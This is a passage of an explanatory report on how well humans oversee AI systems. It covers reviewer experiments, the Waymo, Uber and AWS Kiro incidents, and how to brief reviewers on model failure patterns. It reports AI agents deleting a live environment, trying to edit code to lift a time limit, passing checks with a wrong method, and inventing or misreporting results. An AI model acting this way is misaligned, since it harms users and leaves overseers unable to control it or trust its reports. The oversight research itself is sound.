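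In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

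The agent's trace could also mislead participants. In one attempt at a simpler task, ordering a pizza, the trace showed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. Participants judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong. They recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable plan can still fail at a single step, and a flowchart shows the overall plan more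 clearly than the details of any one step.

For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the agent's ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
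|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. It shows that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. They accepted as many wrong answers as before, with more confidence. With only 12 participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain, and the time difference could be due to chance.

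The new display may have raised confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote its contents by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The screen did not show what the agent's search had missed, and one participant observed that it was possible to check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete.

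### A failure announced in advance

If reviewers missed failures mainly because they didn't expect them, a warning would help a great deal. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, researchers described the system's flaw to participants at the outset. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair.

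The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured whether they would repay money entrusted to them. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left both out. About a third of the professionals had help from the generic model, a third from the fair one and a third from neither.

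The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the model's score for each characteristic, so participants could see when it marked an applicant down for being a woman. They still followed its advice as readily as other participants followed the fair model's. Participants who chose without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and against Italians.

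The professionals chose the applicant the model favored only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant two grades above the other. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were reluctant to rely on the AI and followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. Even so, the AI's modest influence, repeated over thousands of choices, changed which group lost out.

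The incentives also encouraged discrimination, and nobody had asked participants to prevent it. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have maximized their earnings by always following the model. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. The experiment therefore shows that a reviewer who can see a failure and has been warned of it may still let it through if she is rewarded for something else. It provides little evidence about whether people can detect bias.

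### Surprise, rarity and tedium

Set side by side, the experiments show which causes were present in each.

| Experiment | Did people know about the failure? | Was it rare? | Did they have other work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked 13.6% |
| Gorilla in lung scans | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 24 noticed |
| Mitroff and Biggs, ultra-rare items | Yes | Yes | No | Spotted 27% |
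| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | Yes | No | Yes | Well below the 80% of the other group |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Only that answers might be wrong | No | No | Accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, generic model | Yes | No | No | Followed it as readily as a fair model |

People can miss failures even when they expect them. Players overlooked items they were looking for, and operators overlooked faults they had been warned about. People can also miss failures that are common. In one study, half the answers were wrong, and participants accepted almost half of those wrong answers. Tedium is unlikely to explain that result, because each participant judged only eight answers.

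The gorilla study is the clearest case of a miss caused by surprise, because a radiologist told to look for a gorilla would presumably find it. The coding experiment is harder to interpret because its dangerous command was unexpected, appeared once per session and came amid routine prompts, so any of the three causes could explain the result. In the study of agent traces, the errors may have been too hard to find in five minutes.

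None of these experiments warned one group about a failure and left another unwarned, so none measures how many misses a warning would prevent. Anthropic's design could easily measure this by telling half the testers beforehand that an agent sometimes proposes destructive commands. The difference between the halves would show how much of the 86% miss rate was due to surprise. The experiment would also need to count how many harmless commands testers refused, because a warning may make people suspicious of everything.

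### Would motivated experts do better?

A developer protecting her own company's database has more reason to read a command than a paid tester in an artificial project, and she may understand it better. Some evidence suggests that expertise and rewards can help people notice things. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the original video, but argues that expertise can also make inattentional blindness worse. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence conflicted, however, prevalence had the stronger effect.

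Skilled and motivated reviewers still miss failures, even ones they are looking for. In a study of breast cancer screening, researchers inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of an urban hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. They were specialists doing their usual job of looking for cancer, and an unexpected failure would presumably have been harder to notice.

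Anthropic's records of real use are less conclusive. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison can't establish that the check caused the difference. Still, the records show that people working on real projects sometimes let serious harmful actions through.

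The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an expert would stop a dangerous command in her own work. She would probably do better, but these studies don't measure how much better. The screening study suggests that an organisation could find out by placing known errors among its own reviewers' ordinary cases and counting how many they catch.

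## What happened when deployed systems failed in unplanned ways?

In an experiment, researchers choose the failure and know when it occurs. Incidents in real use are less controlled, but they show what information a reviewer had and what her employer had asked her to do. In a well-documented recent case, a person gave a driverless car the wrong answer to a question, and the car acted on it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

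On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a wide street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the opposite direction and stopped.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car hit nobody. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four before the assistant answered and one behind the Waymo car.

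Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its remote assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watch them. The software sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation. An assistant typically answers within seconds, then waits for a request from another car. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The car keeps control throughout and usually resolves the ambiguity before the answer arrives.

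The letter also describes a safeguard against bad advice. The software can reject a suggestion, and Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe paths, for example when a cyclist is about to ride into one. This safeguard helps when the car's sensor data conflicts with the assistant's advice. In Austin, the assistant was wrong about the fact the car had requested, so the software presumably had little basis for overruling the answer.

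The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not describe what the assistant's screen showed. The lights and stop arms may have been hard to see on it, or the assistant may have overlooked them, or seen them and misunderstood the question. The catch therefore failed at one of the first three steps (visible, noticed or understood), but the published evidence doesn't show which. The assistant could have acted in time, because answering "Yes" would probably have kept the car where it was.

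In his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, asked whether the assistant in the incident held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The first two questions seem less likely to lead to an explanation. The Waymo assistants who need no US licence work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the average one-way delay to its US assistants is 150 milliseconds, which matters little to a stationary car.

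All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. Waymo itself said only that its software "can" reject suggestions. The Austin incident is consistent with Waymo's wording, but it shows that the car can still act on a person's mistake.

### A recall for a different cause

Waymo had already recalled its software a month before because its cars drove past school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's explanation, which describes a different failure. Waymo's cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, a widely deployed update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, some cars stopped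 for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

Waymo's description of this failure mentions no request to a remote assistant. A check that starts with a request from the car cannot catch an error if the software never sends that request. Waymo found the problem by looking at many trips together. Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated a rise in similar events and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

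The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. As described, it would not have helped when a person gave the car a wrong answer. An observer would see a Waymo car drive past a stopped bus in either case, so the school district could reasonably conclude that the fix had not worked. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

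The causes of most later incidents remain unknown. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

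An organisation can limit harm while it is still looking for the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety engineer Koopman says the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or routed the cars away from buses. Either a pause or rerouting would have limited the harm from both failures, including the one nobody had yet identified.

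### The test driver in Tempe

The driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had to watch the road and take over whenever the software failed. This was a much broader job than that of the Austin assistant, who had to answer one narrow question.

The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, explains why so much depended on the driver. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Whenever Uber's own system was driving, Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car's warning to the driver came too late to help.

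The driver could have seen the person crossing the road without a warning, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was looking at her phone, so the catch failed at the second step, noticing. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

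A camera in the car could have shown Uber, before anyone died, that its drivers were not watching the road. Uber had the means to review their behaviour after each trip but rarely did so, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. After the crash, it restored the second person and removed the one-second delay.

### Permission that nobody had to give

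Some failures of AI agents never reach a reviewer. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system the previous December. According to employees who spoke to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour interruption.

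By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and it called the incident user error rather than AI error. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that the interruption affected a single service in one region. The employees put more weight on the decision to let an agent work with an engineer's permissions and without a second person's approval.

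Both explanations can be true. The approval prompt was meant to catch harmful actions that an agent proposes under ordinary settings, and the incident happened under different settings. If no second person had to approve the deletion, nobody had a chance to notice or understand it, so the first step failed. Amazon said it then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

An agent may also try to alter a limit that its user has set. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which the company Sakana AI gave its research agent, the AI Scientist, a maximum running time for experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only a finished experiment might have assumed it had stayed within the limit.

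### A right number from a wrong method

Passi and Singh's main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. They observed the laboratory's team on behalf of Data & Society, a research institute. In one task, the agent received measurements of fruit flies moving while a small light switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies.

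The agent's final figures passed the laboratory's check because they were within the permitted margin of the correct ones. The team discovered only by going through the agent's steps that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, the same as the second fly's increase. An agent that uses only the second fly would pass the check, but if it used only the first, it would report 2 and fail. The check was designed to catch wrong numbers, and the output gave no sign that a wrong method had produced the right number.

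The lead researcher also described an error that a closer check can miss. To test whether an agent had analysed a walking fly correctly, he plotted the positions of the fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate if the data are right. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label may be one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible because the legs still alternate.

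Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. In a test cited by Passi and Singh, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents were born farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh argue that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and less into helping users understand the system and see what it is doing. Such a product gives users ways to stop a failure but less help with the earlier steps of noticing and understanding it.

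This laboratory was unusually well placed to find the error. Its staff were evaluating agents, so they had a reason to check how the agent had reached a passing result, and they already knew the correct answer. A scientist who uses an agent for a new analysis has no correct answer to compare with, and she might have no reason to suspect the method if the number looks reasonable.

### How developers oversee coding agents

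For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used coding agents every day. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results.

The limits each developer set on the agent depended on which failures they had imagined or already encountered. One developer, for instance, kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. Like an engineer's list of failure modes, such personal rules can miss failures that nobody has anticipated.

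Few developers watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. One developer also found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover after a correction, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

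Most of the effort went into reviewing finished work, where the developers took shortcuts. The table pairs each shortcut with the kind of failure it would tend to miss. The second column is an inference from how each shortcut works, since the study did not measure missed errors.

| Shortcut | Failure likely to get through |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | A step that departs from the plan |
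| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A fault that no test covers |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | A small error in plausible work |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | A mistake that only a specialist would recognise |

One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

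Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and a developer who asks for one correction may have to review all of it again in case the agent changed something else. Developers were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One participant read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

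The most important disagreement here is whether tests can replace reading the code. One participant argued that nobody needs to look at the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the specification captures exactly what the product manager or designer wants. The argument is sound if those conditions hold, but they are demanding. Tests check for the failures people expect, and the laboratory's fly analysis, for example, passed its test.

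The study has clear limits. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 described their own habits. The participants gave agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues note that longer tasks may call for more monitoring. Samir Passi worked on this study, *The Oversight Fallacy* and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be.

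### Missing successes and missing totals

A single incident can disprove a claim that something never happens, but it cannot show how often that thing happens. Published cases are a poor sample for estimating frequency because successful catches rarely leave a public record. If the Austin assistant had answered "Yes", the car would probably have waited and no investigator would have heard of it. Stokel-Walker reports one success that did become public in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an outside software maintainer refused a harmful change from an AI agent.

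Many failures also go unrecorded. Koopman says the Austin violations were discovered mainly because the district's buses have cameras that film passing cars, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it thought earlier unreported incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A city may therefore have no recorded violations because the cars drive safely or because its buses have no cameras.

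The total number of questions that remote assistants answer is also missing. Every company that Markey questioned declined to say how often its assistants step in. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its driving, partly because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to using requests to measure how autonomous the cars are, but judging the assistants requires knowing how many questions they answer. Twenty wrong answers a year would be an error rate of one in 50 if they answered 1,000 questions about school buses, and one in 5,000 if they answered 100,000.

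The same gap leaves the dispute over Waymo's record unresolved. Its chief safety officer told a local television station that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as people do. To settle the dispute, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met in Austin, and someone would have to count how many human drivers passed stopped buses on the same streets. To judge the human check, Waymo would also have to report how often its assistants answered wrongly and how often the car rejected those answers.

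## What do reviewers need to know about a model's failure patterns?

Few reviewers have time to examine every output carefully, so they have to choose which to check and which to trust. They choose better if they know when the model they are reviewing tends to make mistakes and what those mistakes look like.

### The error boundary

A model's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish it from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. The head-scan tool's decision boundary separates the scans it marks as bleeds from those it marks as clear, while its error boundary separates the scans it marks correctly from those it doesn't.

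An invented example shows why the error boundary is useful. Suppose the tool misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 scans blurred by the patient's movement. The radiologist has time to reread 200 scans and finds every error in them. If she picks the 200 at random, she finds about 10 errors. If she rereads all the blurred scans and picks another 100 at random from the rest, she finds about 41.

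A reviewer has only a belief about which cases the model gets wrong, and she may not have the same information as the model. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor knows whether a patient takes his medication, which his electronic record may not show, while the model may have more recent test results. Errors that follow a clear rule in the model's data can then look random to the doctor.

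### Boundaries that people can learn

Bansal and colleagues had paid online workers play a game to test how people learn an error boundary. The players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so players could not learn the task itself, only when to trust Marvin.

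If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting its recommendation has a positive expected payoff when 4(1 − p) − 16p > 0, or p < 20%. A player therefore needs to know roughly how often Marvin errs on each kind of object, not just that it sometimes errs.

Players learned this gradually. One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after several more mistakes concluded that colour didn't matter.

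Players learned simple error boundaries more easily. They earned more when a single rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when two such rules did. They tended to earn less as the number of visible features grew.

Players also made better choices when Marvin's errors followed the rule consistently. When all the errors fell within the rule, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects within the rule and 15% of those outside it, players barely improved, and only about half made the best choice. Even a player who knew the rule would have gained little from it, because accepting an answer outside the rule earned an average of 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents if Marvin had made no errors there.

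Learning was easier in the game than in most workplaces because players found out after every choice whether they had been right. A reviewer may learn of a missed error months later or never. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

Someone who understands when a model fails can sometimes work around the failure instead of just overriding the model. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One failure made the AI stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could draw enemies out of that quarter and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate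 than a more capable one.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update can make a reviewer's knowledge of a model's failure patterns wrong, even if it makes the model more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

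Suppose a clinician uses a model's predictions for 1,000 patients. The old model made 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she caught them because she checked every younger patient's prediction herself. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, whose predictions she doesn't check, so the number of errors she misses rises from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the same game. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. In some cases, the update only removed errors. For example, a Marvin that had failed on all blue squares now failed only on small ones. These players' results improved. In other cases, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

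The researchers measure this disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

One study retrained small models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Every model improved, but the new versions got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Penalising new errors during training raised that share, at first with little loss of performance. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an extreme update, so these figures don't indicate how much an update changes which cases a large language model gets wrong.

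Language models can also get worse in one respect while improving in another. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made "tool hallucination" more common. An agent hallucinates in this way when it invents a tool, gives a real one the wrong settings or misreports what it returned.

### Teaching failure patterns

Reviewers can learn where a model fails from their own mistakes only if someone tells them about those mistakes, and in medicine or law each mistake may hurt somebody. Researchers have therefore tried teaching reviewers the failure patterns in advance, which they call onboarding.

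In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about its strengths and limitations, what its developers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be stricter than they were. They compared this to what they would want to know about a colleague before asking for a second opinion.

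One way to teach people a model's failure pattern is to show them chosen examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used an algorithm to pick the nine questions that would best show people when to rely on an AI. Participants answered each question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two related questions, and wrote down a rule. The researchers simulated the AI and made it always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so they knew which rules were correct.

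Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote correct rules. All 50 averaged 58.2 out of 100, against 57.6 for people with no teaching, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Participants with correct rules averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because careful people both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

Since half the participants had drawn the wrong lesson, a natural next step was to state the lesson outright. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. Participants practised on an example from each group and learned whether to use or ignore the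 AI for cases like it.

Participants had to say whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. People who had these lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without them. Both groups had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four, so the lessons improved accuracy beyond any benefit from the card. Adding a reminder of the relevant rule beside each photograph did not help further, as that group scored 79.9%.

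With a language model, the lessons made no difference. Participants answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 answered the questions far better than participants did alone, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already gave people reason to be careful.

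A simpler method is to show a short warning next to the cases it applies to. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". In the study, 225 people each judged 30 items in a task that involved detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. The simulated AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another group of five.

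The warnings clearly helped with one pair of similar woodpeckers, which participants could tell apart once they stopped trusting the AI. The warnings did not significantly improve judgements of the difficult hotel reviews, even though there were only two possible answers and anyone told that the AI was 20% accurate could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. A warning may therefore need to include an instruction. Overall, people with the AI and warnings did better than people with no AI on the reviews and the birds, but their advantage over people with the AI alone was not statistically significant on any of the three tasks.

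These experiments mostly used paid online workers and models that sort items into categories. There is less evidence about current language models and agents. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) observes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The closest recent test with an agent is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In that study, a list of the agent's assumptions made reviewers more confident but did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted.

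### Why language models' errors mislead

People who check human work learn to use shortcuts. A careless report often reads badly, an unsure colleague tends to hesitate, and someone who cites a document has usually opened it. These signs are much less reliable with a language model, which can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

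In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, lawyers submitted a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and relied on its answer that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. By November 2025, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, listed more than 500 court cases involving such AI inventions.

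After so much publicity, nearly all lawyers must know that chatbots invent cases. Looking up a case in a legal database takes only a minute or two, so those who still file invented cases mostly lack the habit of checking. But finding a case in the database doesn't show that it supports the argument.

Omissions are harder to spot. A contract summary can leave out a penalty clause even if every sentence in it is true, so the reviewer has to read the contract first.

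An agent's report can also conceal a failed step. Suppose an agent cannot open a contract's attachment but reports that it found no unusual terms there. The reviewer would expect a human assistant to mention an unreadable file, so she may assume the agent read the attachment.

Language models' errors also tend to lack a clear boundary. The same model may summarise one termination clause correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. This resembles the condition in which Marvin's players barely improved, so reviewers will probably learn little from experience alone about where such errors occur. Descriptions of what the errors look like and how to check for them are likely to be more useful.

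### A one-page briefing

The following briefing is for people who review an AI system's summaries of supply contracts. The system and all the figures are invented.

| Known pattern | How often | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an exception or a limit on liability | 18 of 200 summaries | A complete, well-written summary | Read the liability section and every schedule, then look for each term in the summary |
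| Gives a term that a later amendment changed | 9 of 40 contracts with amendments | The right clause number with the old figure | Read the latest amendment first |
| Cites a clause that doesn't support the statement | 5 of 200 summaries | An ordinary clause number | Open the clause |
| Reports on an attachment it could not read | 4 of 12 contracts with an unreadable file | "No unusual terms in the attachments" | Open every attachment |

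| About this briefing | |
|---|---|
| Model version | 3.1, with the standard instructions |
| Date of test | 2 November 2026 |
| Tested on | 200 supply contracts in English, up to 80 pages long |
| Not tested | Leases, loans, other languages, handwritten changes, longer contracts |
| Valid until | Any change to the model or its instructions |

The briefing follows three principles that Cabrera and colleagues drew from earlier research. Each description should tell people what to do, be simple enough to remember, and cover a failure that is common or serious. Reviewers would probably stop reading a sheet with forty patterns, even though it would be more complete.

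The frequencies help a manager decide which checks are worth the time. If a check reliably finds an error and costs $10 of a reviewer's time, and missing the error costs $2,000 on average, the check pays for itself when the error occurs in more than one case in 200. All four patterns occur well above that rate. The denominators matter as well. All nine errors in the 200 contracts came from the 40 with amendments, where the rate is more than one in five. The rate across all 200 would make the problem look minor.

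A pattern that never appeared in the test may still exist. If none of the 200 summaries named the wrong party, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. At that rate, 5,000 summaries a year would include 75 such errors.

After an update, the organisation should run the new version on the same 200 contracts. Suppose the old version summarised 180 correctly and the new one summarises 190 correctly, including 174 of the original 180. The compatibility score is 174 ÷ 180, or about 97%. The update has fixed 16 summaries and broken 6. Reviewers most need to hear about those 6, because they had learned to trust the system on those contracts.

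### Could a list narrow attention?

The main objection to such a briefing is that reviewers may check only for the listed patterns. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw warnings on difficult items appeared to rely on the AI more when there was no warning. This helped them, because the AI was right on 95% of the items without warnings. If it had also had an undocumented failure, participants would have missed more errors by relying on it in this way.

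Mozannar and colleagues came closer to testing the objection by including two topics in their final questions that the teaching had left out. When taught participants handed a question to the AI, they scored about eight points lower on those two topics than on the topics they had studied. Untaught participants showed no such gap. But few questions covered the missing topics, and the difference could be due to chance.

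Without a list of the model's failure patterns, the radiologist with 200 scans to reread finds about 8 of the 40 errors on blurred scans and 2 of the 10 elsewhere. If she knows from the list that the model often errs on blurred scans, she finds all 40 errors there but only about 1 of the other 10, so she finds 32 more errors on blurred scans and about 1 fewer elsewhere. Even if the list made her ignore the other scans completely, she would miss only 2 errors that she would have found without it. The list would then do more harm than good only if each of those 2 errors were more than 16 times as serious as an error on a blurred scan.

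Failures missing from a list of known patterns could be more serious than those on it, because developers may already have dealt with the worst of the known ones. For example, an unlisted failure might file the finding of a bleed under the wrong patient's name. The case for giving reviewers a list is also weaker if the listed patterns make up only a small share of all errors.

Organisations can reduce the risk and still tell reviewers what they know. They can reserve part of each reviewer's time for cases picked at random, as the radiologist did with her second hundred scans, and ask the reviewer to read those without the list. They can also avoid marking the remaining cases as safe, since a case may lack a warning only because nobody has tested it. These measures give reviewers some time to look for unlisted failures, but they don't show whether a reviewer trained on known failures would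 recognise a new one.

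## Does training on known failures prepare reviewers for new ones?

Practising a known failure can help people handle the same failure in a new form if they practise varied versions of it without knowing what is coming. There is little evidence that such practice prepares them for a different kind of failure. The most direct experiments involved pilots and engineering students in simulators, so applying their results to people who review an AI system's work takes some guesswork.

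### Pilots and unfamiliar emergencies

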